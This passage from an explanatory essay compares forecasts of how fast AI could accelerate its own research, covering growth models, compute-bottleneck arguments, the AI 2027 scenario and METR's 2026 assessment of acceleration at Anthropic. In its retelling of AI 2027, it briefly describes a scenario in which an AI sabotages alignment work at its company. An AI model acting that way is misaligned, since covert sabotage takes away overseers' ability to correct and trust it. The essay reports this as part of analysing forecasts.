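The loops also reinforce one another, because better software provides more AI labour for designing chips, and better chips provide more AI labour for improving software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this mathematically. They start from a standard kind of growth model in which ideas get harder to find, so steady growth requires a steadily growing research effort. They then divide research into sectors and let discoveries and automation in each sector make research in the others more productive. They look for the condition under which growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising.

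They find that automation can offset diminishing returns both technologically, because discoveries in one field speed up research in another, and economically, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

A simplified case with only software and chip research shows how the technological loop works. It assumes that AI labour is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by chip efficiency, that better chips replace old ones at once, and that AI does all software research but only a share a of the tasks in chip research. It also assumes that chip research tasks can partly substitute for one another, so that doubling AI labour multiplies chip research by 2ᵃ.

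Now double the AI labour. Software research doubles, and in the long run this adds as many doublings of software efficiency as the value of r for software. Chip research rises by a factor of 2ᵃ, which adds a times r for chips. Growth is explosive if the two add up to more than one doubling of AI labour:

r for software + (a × r for chips) > 1

Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 5 for the r of AI chips from 2006 to 2022, though they think it may be somewhat too high. If AI does 5% of chip research, that contributes 0.05 × 5, or 0.25, toward the threshold of 1 at which growth accelerates, so software needs an r of only 0.75. Since the best guess for software's r ranges from 0.5 to 2, a little automation outside software could make acceleration much more likely.

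Davidson and colleagues fitted a simulation to recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, produces a singularity within six years. A singularity in such models means that output heads towards infinity by a finite date, so the date is best read as a sign that growth would be extremely fast within those years.

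Six years is much longer than the months in the software-only examples, but the 2026 result depends less on software research because the rest of the economy supplies part of the feedback. Someone who thinks r is around 0.8 can therefore reject the software-only explosion and still expect growth to accelerate within a few years of full automation.

Davidson and colleagues also consider economies in which tasks can't make up for one another, so the tasks AI can't yet do hold back the rest. They find that these bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The pace of automation across the rest of the economy therefore matters as much as what happens inside the AI companies. Automation there depends on factories, laboratories and regulators, where progress has usually been much slower than in software.

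## The takeoff forecasts of the AI Futures Project

Forethought's estimates start once AI does all AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, starts earlier, when AI takes over only the coding. It is a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive by the end of 2027. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had objected to measuring takeoff by world output.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the pace of the story in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*. They measure takeoff from the first AI that codes better than any person to superintelligence. They assume that this first AI arrives in March 2027 and that the company building it gets no more chips afterwards. Their median estimate for the length of takeoff is about a year.

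### How years become months

The forecast has four milestones. The first is a superhuman coder, which does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has researchers. People still decide which experiments to run at this stage. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do everything the best human researcher does, with the same advantages in speed and number, at which point AI research is fully automated. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is better than the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher. The fourth is superintelligence, which has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

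Kokotajlo and Lifland give two numbers for each milestone. The first is the research speed-up, which is how many times faster AI software improves than it would with human researchers alone. The second is how many years the company's human researchers would need to reach the next milestone with the same chips but no help from AI.

Calendar time is the time people alone would need, divided by the speed-up from AI. People alone would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. A constant speed-up of 5 would cut that to about ten months. But the AI improves along the way, and the speed-up reaches 25 by the time the superhuman AI researcher arrives. If the speed-up rises by a constant percentage for each equal amount of progress, it is about 11 halfway through the work, and the whole step takes a little under five months.

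| Starting point | Research speed-up | Years people alone would need for the next step | Time if the speed-up stays the same | Time if it rises steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | 10 months | 5 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | 9 months | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | 5 months | 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | | | |

The last column comes from applying this arithmetic to the forecast's medians, and is close to what Kokotajlo and Lifland got by simulation (0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years). Their first figure is a bit lower because they gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be as good at research as the best person. In total, AI does 118 years of human research in about ten months in the forecast.

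The human-only years rise so steeply because of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that AI will match the company's median researcher after a total of about ten years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and its best researcher after five more, which multiplies the total by 1.5. The next gap is twice as large by definition, so closing it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to almost 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table. If matching the best researcher took ten extra years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years.

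The median of about a year is very uncertain. For the last step, the 80% interval for how long humans alone would need is 2.4 to a million years, and the interval for when superintelligence arrives is June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland thus gave at least a 10% chance that better software alone would not produce superintelligence this century. Professional forecasters at FutureSearch, whom they consulted on the first two steps, expected the first to take about 0.55 years and the second about one year.

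### Where the speed-ups come from

A superhuman coder might make coding a hundred times as fast, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate the overall speedup by multiplying several smaller gains. For example, a company could give all its chips to its most valuable project for a while, because that project's next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one finished. It could also design smaller experiments and catch more bugs before wasting a run. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5.

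Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the speed-up of 25 by first imagining that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast. Each person would then have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of their own time. They estimate that such a cut would slow research to 22% of its pace, and 22% of 30 is about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then cut the result by about half, to 26, because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

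The evidence for these factors is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the penalty for lost computing power on a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose answers they then adjusted. The factor for skill came from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The method that produced 5.8 for the superhuman coder also gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected as too high. They took that as a sign that 5 might be too high as well.

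### Smooth progress with late effects

In the forecast, AI improves without jumps, as the continuous view expects, and each system is somewhat better than the one before. By early 2026, AI makes software progress 1.5 times as fast. Lifland retells the plot in *50* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Until the end of 2026, AI mostly gets better at coding. A company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, and its AI becomes superintelligent in about a year. An "industrial explosion", in which robots build more robots, follows in 2028.

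The physical economy therefore changes last, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Christiano had argued that a slightly weaker AI would come first and have nearly as much effect on the world. In *AI 2027* the slightly weaker AI comes only a few months earlier, and the company uses it mainly for more AI research. It has no time to spread through the economy. If the industrial explosion doubled world output within a year, the scenario would probably count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though its progress is continuous.

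Yudkowsky expected the danger to arrive before companies had automated much research. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain's staff automate the research themselves and notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment work. A committee of company and government officials then votes on whether to slow down. So some people could act on the warnings, but they have only a few months to do it.

The public sees so little in the story partly because OpenBrain has a large lead. Lifland told AXRP that the company's internal AI was often at least a few months ahead of anything outsiders could see, and that a closer race would probably shrink this gap. By December 2025, Kokotajlo no longer expected any company to have such a large lead, which makes the story's secrecy less plausible than its speed.

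### The AI Futures Model

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its milestone-based calculations with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single simulation of both timelines and takeoff. Like Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, it tracks effective compute, lets automation speed up research, and assumes that each further gain in software takes more research than the last. Davidson used the human brain to estimate how much computation AGI would need. The new model instead extrapolates a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. The AI Futures Project notes that Davidson's model, which originally gave 2040 for AGI, gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

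In the new model, takeoff starts at a weaker milestone, the automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff but doesn't have to be 30 times as fast or as numerous. From there the model treats two research skills separately. Coding covers everything involved in carrying out experiments, while research taste is judgment about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what the results show.

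With unlimited coding labour but today's research judgment, a company would soon be waiting for chips to run its experiments. Lifland recalled that the model caps the speed-up from coding alone at roughly 15 times. Better judgment makes each experiment more useful, so judgment that is five times better produces five times as much progress from each unit of computing power. Judgment must have a limit too, but the group thinks that limit is much further away and so expects judgment to drive any very fast takeoff.

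Whether better research taste alone can sustain an explosion depends on two quantities. β is the number of orders of magnitude by which cumulative research must grow to make software ten times as efficient. M is the number of orders of magnitude by which research productivity rises, through better taste, when software becomes ten times as efficient. If M is greater than β, progress accelerates, and the group calls this a taste-only singularity. Suppose instead that a tenfold gain in software efficiency requires doubling all the research ever done but makes research only 1.8 times as productive. The next tenfold gain then requires twice as much research, done 1.8 times as fast, so it takes about 11% longer.

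Lifland's median values put M slightly below β, so if only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. The ratio of M to β, which plays the same role as r in Forethought's work, is about 0.8. In the *AI 2027* forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in *AI 2027*.

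Most of the change comes from how quickly AI's taste improves in the model. The group combined a survey estimate of how much better the top researchers are than the median ones with data on how fast AI has moved through the human range in other fields. It estimated β by running the simulation over roughly the past decade of AI progress. This is better than guessing how many years people would need, but it assumes that judgment will improve much as other skills have.

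Takeoff doesn't stop if M is below β, because in the new model, unlike in the 2025 forecast, the company can keep adding chips. Takeoffs that last months usually need judgment that improves fast enough for each improvement to speed up the next. Otherwise the company may have to wait years for enough extra computing power to reach superintelligence. The new model therefore produces fewer very fast takeoffs than the old one, but also fewer that last for decades.

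With Lifland's parameters, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within a year and a 43% chance that it would within three. His own forecasts were 30% and 60%. He raised the second figure more because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, which takes longer to have an effect. Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment towards faster takeoffs. In the interview, Lifland put his median at two years and his 80th percentile at ten or more.

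Subtracting one median date from another does not give these lengths. Lifland's median dates for an automated coder and for AI that beats top experts at practically every cognitive task were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. Both distributions have long tails of very late dates, which push the median date of the later event further into the future.

The model also links takeoff speed to timelines. If a small increase in effective compute is enough to automate coding, a small increase is probably enough for the later steps too, so early automation tends to come with a fast takeoff. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have doublings that shrink faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right. He thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast, because there would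 be far more chips by then. Davidson's model had also produced mixed results on this question.

### Changes in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) mostly changed the dates in its forecasts. AI had improved at coding faster than expected, so Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo also made minor changes that led him to forecast a slightly faster takeoff.

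A second update, in August, had a larger effect on the forecast of takeoff itself. Until then, a better algorithm immediately improved the AI in the simulation. The AI Futures Project now simulated the training run a company needs before it can use the improvement, which made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Going by Davidson's spreadsheet estimates for retraining, the omission had been substantial.

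Lifland also raised his estimates of research taste after seeing early results from a test by P-Zero Research, which had the opposite effect on his forecast. In December, Kokotajlo had expected little new evidence about takeoff within a year, but these results provided some. Brendan Halstead, who joined the other two as a forecaster, worried that real research has delays that no such model includes, so he gave a quarter of his simulations a minimum takeoff of six months. He also capped many of the longest takeoffs, since AI would probably speed up chip production too.

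The August update also compared events with the original story, *AI 2027*, and found that they were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of its pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison supports the early part of the story, but the takeoff hadn't started, so that part remains untested. The authors said that all their forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 that recommends a slowdown, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments hadn't acted.

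### Criticism and replies

Some of the best-known criticism concerned dates. Lifland told AXRP that the blogger titotal had made some good points in a critique, which the group used to adjust its model, but had been too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had helped him find problems earlier.

The timelines model had a serious mistake in how it handled partial automation. If AI made research twice as fast, the model permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, which ignored diminishing returns. Correcting this, along with lowering the estimates of how much AI helps before it automates coding, made the forecast date for a superhuman coder about two years later. The takeoff forecast largely avoided the mistake because its estimates of how many years humans alone would need already allowed for improvements getting harder to find.

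Two objections apply directly to takeoff, and Kokotajlo and Lifland answered both in their 2025 supplement. One uses Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. The argument is that if researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI can't do, research can't go more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that an AI with excellent judgment could choose experiments several times as valuable, even if each took as long as before. This is a good answer to the arithmetic, because the law limits how fast a fixed list of tasks gets done and better judgment changes the list.

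But the reply requires AI's judgment to improve far beyond that of the best people. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that AI at the limits of intelligence would choose experiments at least a thousand times as well as top researchers. They reasoned that human skill has a long upper tail with no visible ceiling, so a population a thousand times larger would probably include someone much better than today's best. They also argued that AI designs could vary far more than people do. These arguments make some improvement beyond the human range likely, but give little reason to expect a thousandfold improvement rather than a tenfold one.

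The other objection came from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI. They argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data, and that even if it started higher, it would soon fall. Software would then improve less than tenfold before the explosion stopped. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that r would probably stay well above 1, because they thought Davidson's correction for new capabilities, which doubled r, was too small. As an example, they wrote that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best programs.

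Eight months later, their group's model had a median of about 0.8 for the closest equivalent of r, counting only improvements in taste. The value was still above 1 in a large minority of simulations, so the group still considered a software-only explosion possible. But in the median case, the group had moved most of the way to Erdil and Barnett's position on software, and superintelligence within a few years now depended partly on a growing supply of chips.

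## Models in which compute and factories set the pace

Erdil and Barnett also expect AI to improve smoothly and to speed up economic growth enormously, but they disagree with Davidson and the AI Futures Project about where the acceleration starts. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they accept that there would be about an even chance of AI software improving faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips if progress depended only on research effort. They doubt that it does, because experiments also need chips. If extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips, an acceleration can last only as long as the chip supply keeps up. Erdil and Barnett think keeping it up would require AI at work throughout the chip industry and probably well beyond it.

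Erdil (*The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, 2025) gave about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. Eth and Davidson's 30% to 60% isn't directly comparable, because they assumed that AI already does all AI research, while Erdil's figure also accounts for the chance that it won't within ten years. Erdil admitted that his arguments were not very strong, and said that if they were wrong he would put the chance at about 50%.

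### A million researchers on the same chips

Suppose a company's chips can run a hundred large experiments a day, and a million AI researchers replace its staff. The researchers will have far more than a hundred ideas a day, so most will have to wait for chips. The extra researchers can still help by choosing better experiments, making them smaller or learning more from each result.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Here it is the percentage by which companies raise computation per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of either input limits total output, but if it is above 1, enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

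In the standard formula, with both inputs weighted equally, research output is (½Kˢ + ½Lˢ)^(1/s), where K is computation, L is labour, s is (σ − 1)/σ, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. When K stays at 1 and L rises from 1 to 100, the increase in output depends on σ. If σ is 0.7, s is about −0.43 and 100ˢ is about 0.14. The average of 1 and 0.14 is 0.57, and raising that to the power 1/s gives an output of about 3.7. If σ is 2, s is 0.5 and 100ˢ is 10. The average of 1 and 10 is 5.5, and squaring that gives an output of about 30.

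| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the researchers | With unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |

The limit is lower if computation matters more than labour to begin with. With a weight of two thirds on computation and an elasticity of 0.7, unlimited researchers would multiply output by only 2.6.

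A limit of five times means the acceleration is a one-time gain. Research input at leading AI companies, counting both staff and chips, has been growing about threefold a year, so it would grow fivefold in about a year and a half even without automation. If chips keep growing as they have, full automation would put software about a year and a half ahead of its old path, and progress would then continue at roughly its old rate.

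Whether progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips depends on both r and the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, an r greater than 1 is enough. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research has to exceed 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* therefore cut its estimate of r to a third of its original value, and the same cut takes its higher estimate for language models, based on counts of published papers, from about 1.9 to about 0.6. If the elasticity is below 1, progress can't keep accelerating unless new ideas get easier to find as software improves, and if they did, human researchers alone could already have set off an explosion.

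Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so they used 0.7, a study's estimate of the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They thought a value that low would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also noted that, of the fields they had studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computation for experiments and the fastest software progress, at three to four times a year each. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't rule out that researchers could manage with fewer.

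Their other evidence is that programming tools have already automated much of the coding in research without causing an explosion. This is weak evidence that full automation wouldn't cause one, because Davidson's formula also gives small gains while people still do most of the tasks.

### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computation became far cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the elasticity measures how strongly the companies responded by using more computation per researcher.

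The result was 2.58, which would mean that researchers can readily substitute for computation. But an experiment on a larger model takes more computation, so the same amount of computation covers less research as models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore counted experiments near the scale of the largest models, dividing each company's research computation by the computation it used for training. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

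The two results come from the same spending records. Computation became cheaper relative to researchers, yet companies devoted a growing share of their budgets to it, as they would if it could replace people. But training runs grew so quickly that an experiment at the largest scale became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies kept buying these experiments, which is consistent with the view that nothing could replace them.

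The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was a third of training computation at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they warned that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is that experiments took 90% of research and development computation and final training runs took 10%.

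The first result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. The estimate stayed at 2.3 when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, but fell to 1.49 when they used only the years since 2020 and to 0.89 when they changed how they calculated the price of computation. They described the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold.

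*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up whose nine co-authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the earlier findings inconclusive. It recommends randomised trials of labour and computing budgets inside AI companies, along with two cheaper substitutes. One would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The other would ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

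Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the strength of the whole feedback loop without needing the elasticity. They measured AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. On their figures, progress sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research effort, a gain of about 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that figure, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9% a point. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

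*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a combination of many tasks, only some of which AI can do. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, so, as in Davidson's model, the tasks left to humans limit output. That limit rises about sixfold each time AI takes over half of the remaining human tasks. Tadepalli used the growing length of the tasks AI can complete to estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, and found it fast enough in 85% of simulations. AI also has to become cheaper to run quickly enough to supply the extra labour, which happened in 56%. Both conditions held in 49%.

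That 49% is a share of simulations spanning the published estimates, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as a probability. It also leaves out the compute needed for experiments. AI can ease the human bottleneck by learning to do human tasks, but it can't remove the need for chips in the same way. So the result weakens one common objection to a software explosion but doesn't address Erdil and Barnett's.

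Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, raised another possible limit in a July 2026 report, which Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises. Millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work, coordinate it and combine the results, which could delay an explosion even without a shortage of chips.

### The case for broad automation

Erdil and Barnett also concluded that AI would add most to growth by doing ordinary work. Between 1988 and 2022, research and development accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in American output per hour, while investment in equipment and buildings accounted for about half. Companies also spend roughly twenty times as much on all labour as on labour for research. Erdil and Barnett argued that the larger economy could then pay for more chips, factories and research.

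This is a good argument about where most of the money is, but it has less bearing on speed. Research on AI software is a tiny part of the economy, so the historical figures can't show what would happen if that research suddenly went many times as fast.

They also expect AI to take over many ordinary jobs before it can do all of a researcher's. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. Medical scientists are a poor comparison because, unlike AI researchers, they handle tissue samples and toxic materials. Erdil makes the stronger argument that real research involves long projects, messy information and other people. An AI that could manage all of this could probably do most other remote work too.

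Even so, automating AI research might take far fewer chips than automating the rest of the economy. Erdil estimated that all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second in late 2024. If an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, or about 10¹⁵ operations a second, those chips could run four million workers. That is a tiny fraction of the world's workforce but many times the number of AI researchers. So AI that was good enough to do both AI research and other work could fill the research jobs long before the rest.

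Erdil thought AI work would overtake human work in the wider economy in about twenty years. By then, $10 trillion a year of spending could buy around ten times the computing power of all human brains. His median estimate for the automation of all remote work was also twenty years, and he gave about a 30% chance of it happening within ten.

His colleague Tamay Besiroglu largely agrees. The two worked on AI forecasting at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. According to *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Metacast's page for a 2025 podcast interview, they found an intelligence explosion implausible but were convinced that the economy would eventually double every year or two. Such growth would be far faster than any in history, so they don't expect a gentle takeoff despite their late dates for AGI.

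Erdil and Barnett expect several waves of automation to displace workers and change public opinion before AI brings explosive growth, whereas in *AI 2027* the public sees little beforehand.

### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates much of this picture. In the simulation, a planner who knows how the economy works divides the world's output among consumption, chips, AI research and ordinary investment. More computation for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more computation for running it adds digital workers. Both raise output, which pays for more chips and research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that GATE sets the computation needed for AGI with the same brain-based method as Davidson's 2023 model.

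Several things slow the loop. Expanding chip production faster costs disproportionately more, chips wear out quickly, and both hardware and software approach physical limits. Unlike better software, which improves every existing chip, better hardware improves only new ones.

GATE's design largely rules out an explosion driven by software alone, so we can't use the model to judge whether one could happen. Software progress in GATE depends on how much money the planner spends on research, so more AI researchers speed it up only by making the economy richer. Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build GATE, say in *AI and explosive growth redux* that a software explosion would be possible in the model only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year.

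The model is more informative about growth when chips and factories set the pace. With the default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. Growth is this fast even though the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only about 0.61, lower than the manufacturing figure Erdil and Barnett used. A low elasticity is much less of an obstacle here than in a single laboratory, because the supply of chips can grow along with everything else.

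Potlogea and Ho then added to the model investors who doubt how far automation can go, companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who never move to new jobs. With all three, growth still reached 12% a year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies, when AI could do 40% of tasks.

GATE's calendar dates are much less believable. By default, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, when the largest announced project was $500 billion. Growth would reach 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho called extremely unlikely. The model also assumes AI can do physical jobs without anyone building robots for them. Epoch AI says in the documentation that the outputs are not its forecasts.

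### Chips and robots

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, attributes the slower takeoff to two feedback loops that need physical production.

The chip loop starts when AI can do a knowledge worker's job. A chip that costs about $2 an hour to run might then earn $20 or more. Its owners would spend the profit on more chips, which would run more AI workers and train better ones. Chips also improve as the industry invests in research, so each round of spending buys more computing power per dollar. Something like this loop may already be happening on a small scale, since the leading companies' computing power has grown three- to fourfold a year and their revenue four- to fivefold. But investors have paid for much of that growth in advance, so it doesn't yet show that the loop can fund itself.

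The robot loop removes the limit that human workers place on growth. If a country doubles its factories but not its workforce, output rises by much less than double. If it can also build robots to do the work, it can double both and so double output. Suppose a robot and its tools cost $50,000 and produce $20,000 a year after running costs, and the owners spend $15,000 of that on more robots. The number of robots then grows by 30% a year and doubles in a little over two and a half years. If the robots and AI also do research, they make each new robot cheaper or more productive, and growth speeds up.

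80,000 Hours suggests that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots if companies converted them. Each round of the loop takes at least as long as building the solar panels, chip plants and robots in it, and nobody knows how short that time could become.

80,000 Hours estimates that these loops would take five to 20 years to transform the economy, compared with three to 12 months for an intelligence explosion driven by software. Its example of the slower path is the GATE model's projection, which starts when AI can do 10% of tasks. In this projection, world output doubles within five years and is by then growing 20% a year. After 15 years, it is 30 times larger and growing 50% a year.

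Growth of 50% a year doubles output in about 21 months. GATE's default path therefore includes a four-year doubling well before any one-year doubling, and counts as a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. The growth is still fast in the ordinary sense, since a child born at the start would leave school in an economy more than 30 times as large.

The five-year end of the range is close to the six years in the 2026 simulation by Davidson and colleagues. People who expect a software explosion mostly expect the physical loops to take over once AI is already far better than people at designing chips and robots. 80,000 Hours thinks a software loop is more likely than not, but is unsure how far it would go.

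### Replies from the software side

Davidson answered the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which quotes Epoch AI's passage about manufacturing. His 2023 model already allowed for bottlenecks, using an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67 between tasks. The dispute is over whether a similar figure applies to researchers and their experiments.

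There are good reasons to doubt that manufacturing figures apply to AI research. The figures come from fairly modest changes in wages and equipment, while full automation could multiply research labour a thousandfold. Factory workers also have little control over how many machines their work needs, whereas researchers choose their own experiments. They can test an idea on a small model and predict how it would behave at full size, and the better judgment that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from AI would help with this.

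Software progress could also supply some of the missing experiments if a company stopped enlarging its models for a while. If software became ten times as efficient, the same chips could run ten times as many experiments on models as capable as the old ones, and the shortage of chips would matter much less. Software progress doesn't have this effect in Whitfill and Wu's second version, because better algorithms make the research experiments and the largest training run more efficient by the same factor.

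This works only if what researchers learn on small models holds for large ones. Erdil doubts that it does because many improvements work only at large scale, and much the same concern made Eth and Davidson cautious about their estimates of r. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives this some support. It suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few changes that help more as training runs grow, and that better data may account for most software progress.

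Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because companies kept making the runs larger. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have reason to look for methods that suited those chips.

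## What AI research and the economy showed by late 2026

Christiano expected AI to speed up research and earn enormous sums before it did all the work of AI research, while Yudkowsky expected little of either. By late 2026, AI was speeding up research at the companies that build it, but its earnings were still tiny compared with the world economy.

### The pace of research at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave a small METR team access to internal data for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. The team studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training computation, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*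 that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

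The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The 1.4 figure is probably more relevant to the takeoff debate, since Christiano and Davidson were forecasting the pace of the whole field.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speed-up in overall progress, so software research must have sped up by more than overall progress did. On Eth and Davidson's rough count, AI capacity used to double about six times a year, with four doublings from software and two from hardware. At twice that pace, it would double 12 times a year. If hardware still supplied two of those doublings, software would supply ten, or 2.5 times as many as before. With an overall speed-up of 1.4 times, software would supply 1.6 times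 as many as before.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but it had no decisive evidence and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, and in informal polls some put the speed-up as high as 12 times. METR mostly discounted those high estimates because people had answered without much thought. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

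If the guess is right, AI alone made software progress about 2.2 times as fast. By Davidson's 2023 formula, that means AI had taken over about 55% of research tasks if it did only as much work on each of its tasks as people did on theirs, or 23% if it did unlimited work on them. The formula leaves out the chips that experiments need, so the share could be higher. Still, people evidently did a good deal of the research, and AI had not yet carried out a major model-training project on its own.

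### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting it requires the company to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation of research as a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's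 July models had already crossed the twofold threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR but not on this assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it.

The policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects, so the company could meet the threshold on a forecast alone, which outsiders would find hard to check. It is also hard to say which way the company's interests would bias such a forecast, because fast progress appeals to investors but crossing the threshold invites scrutiny.

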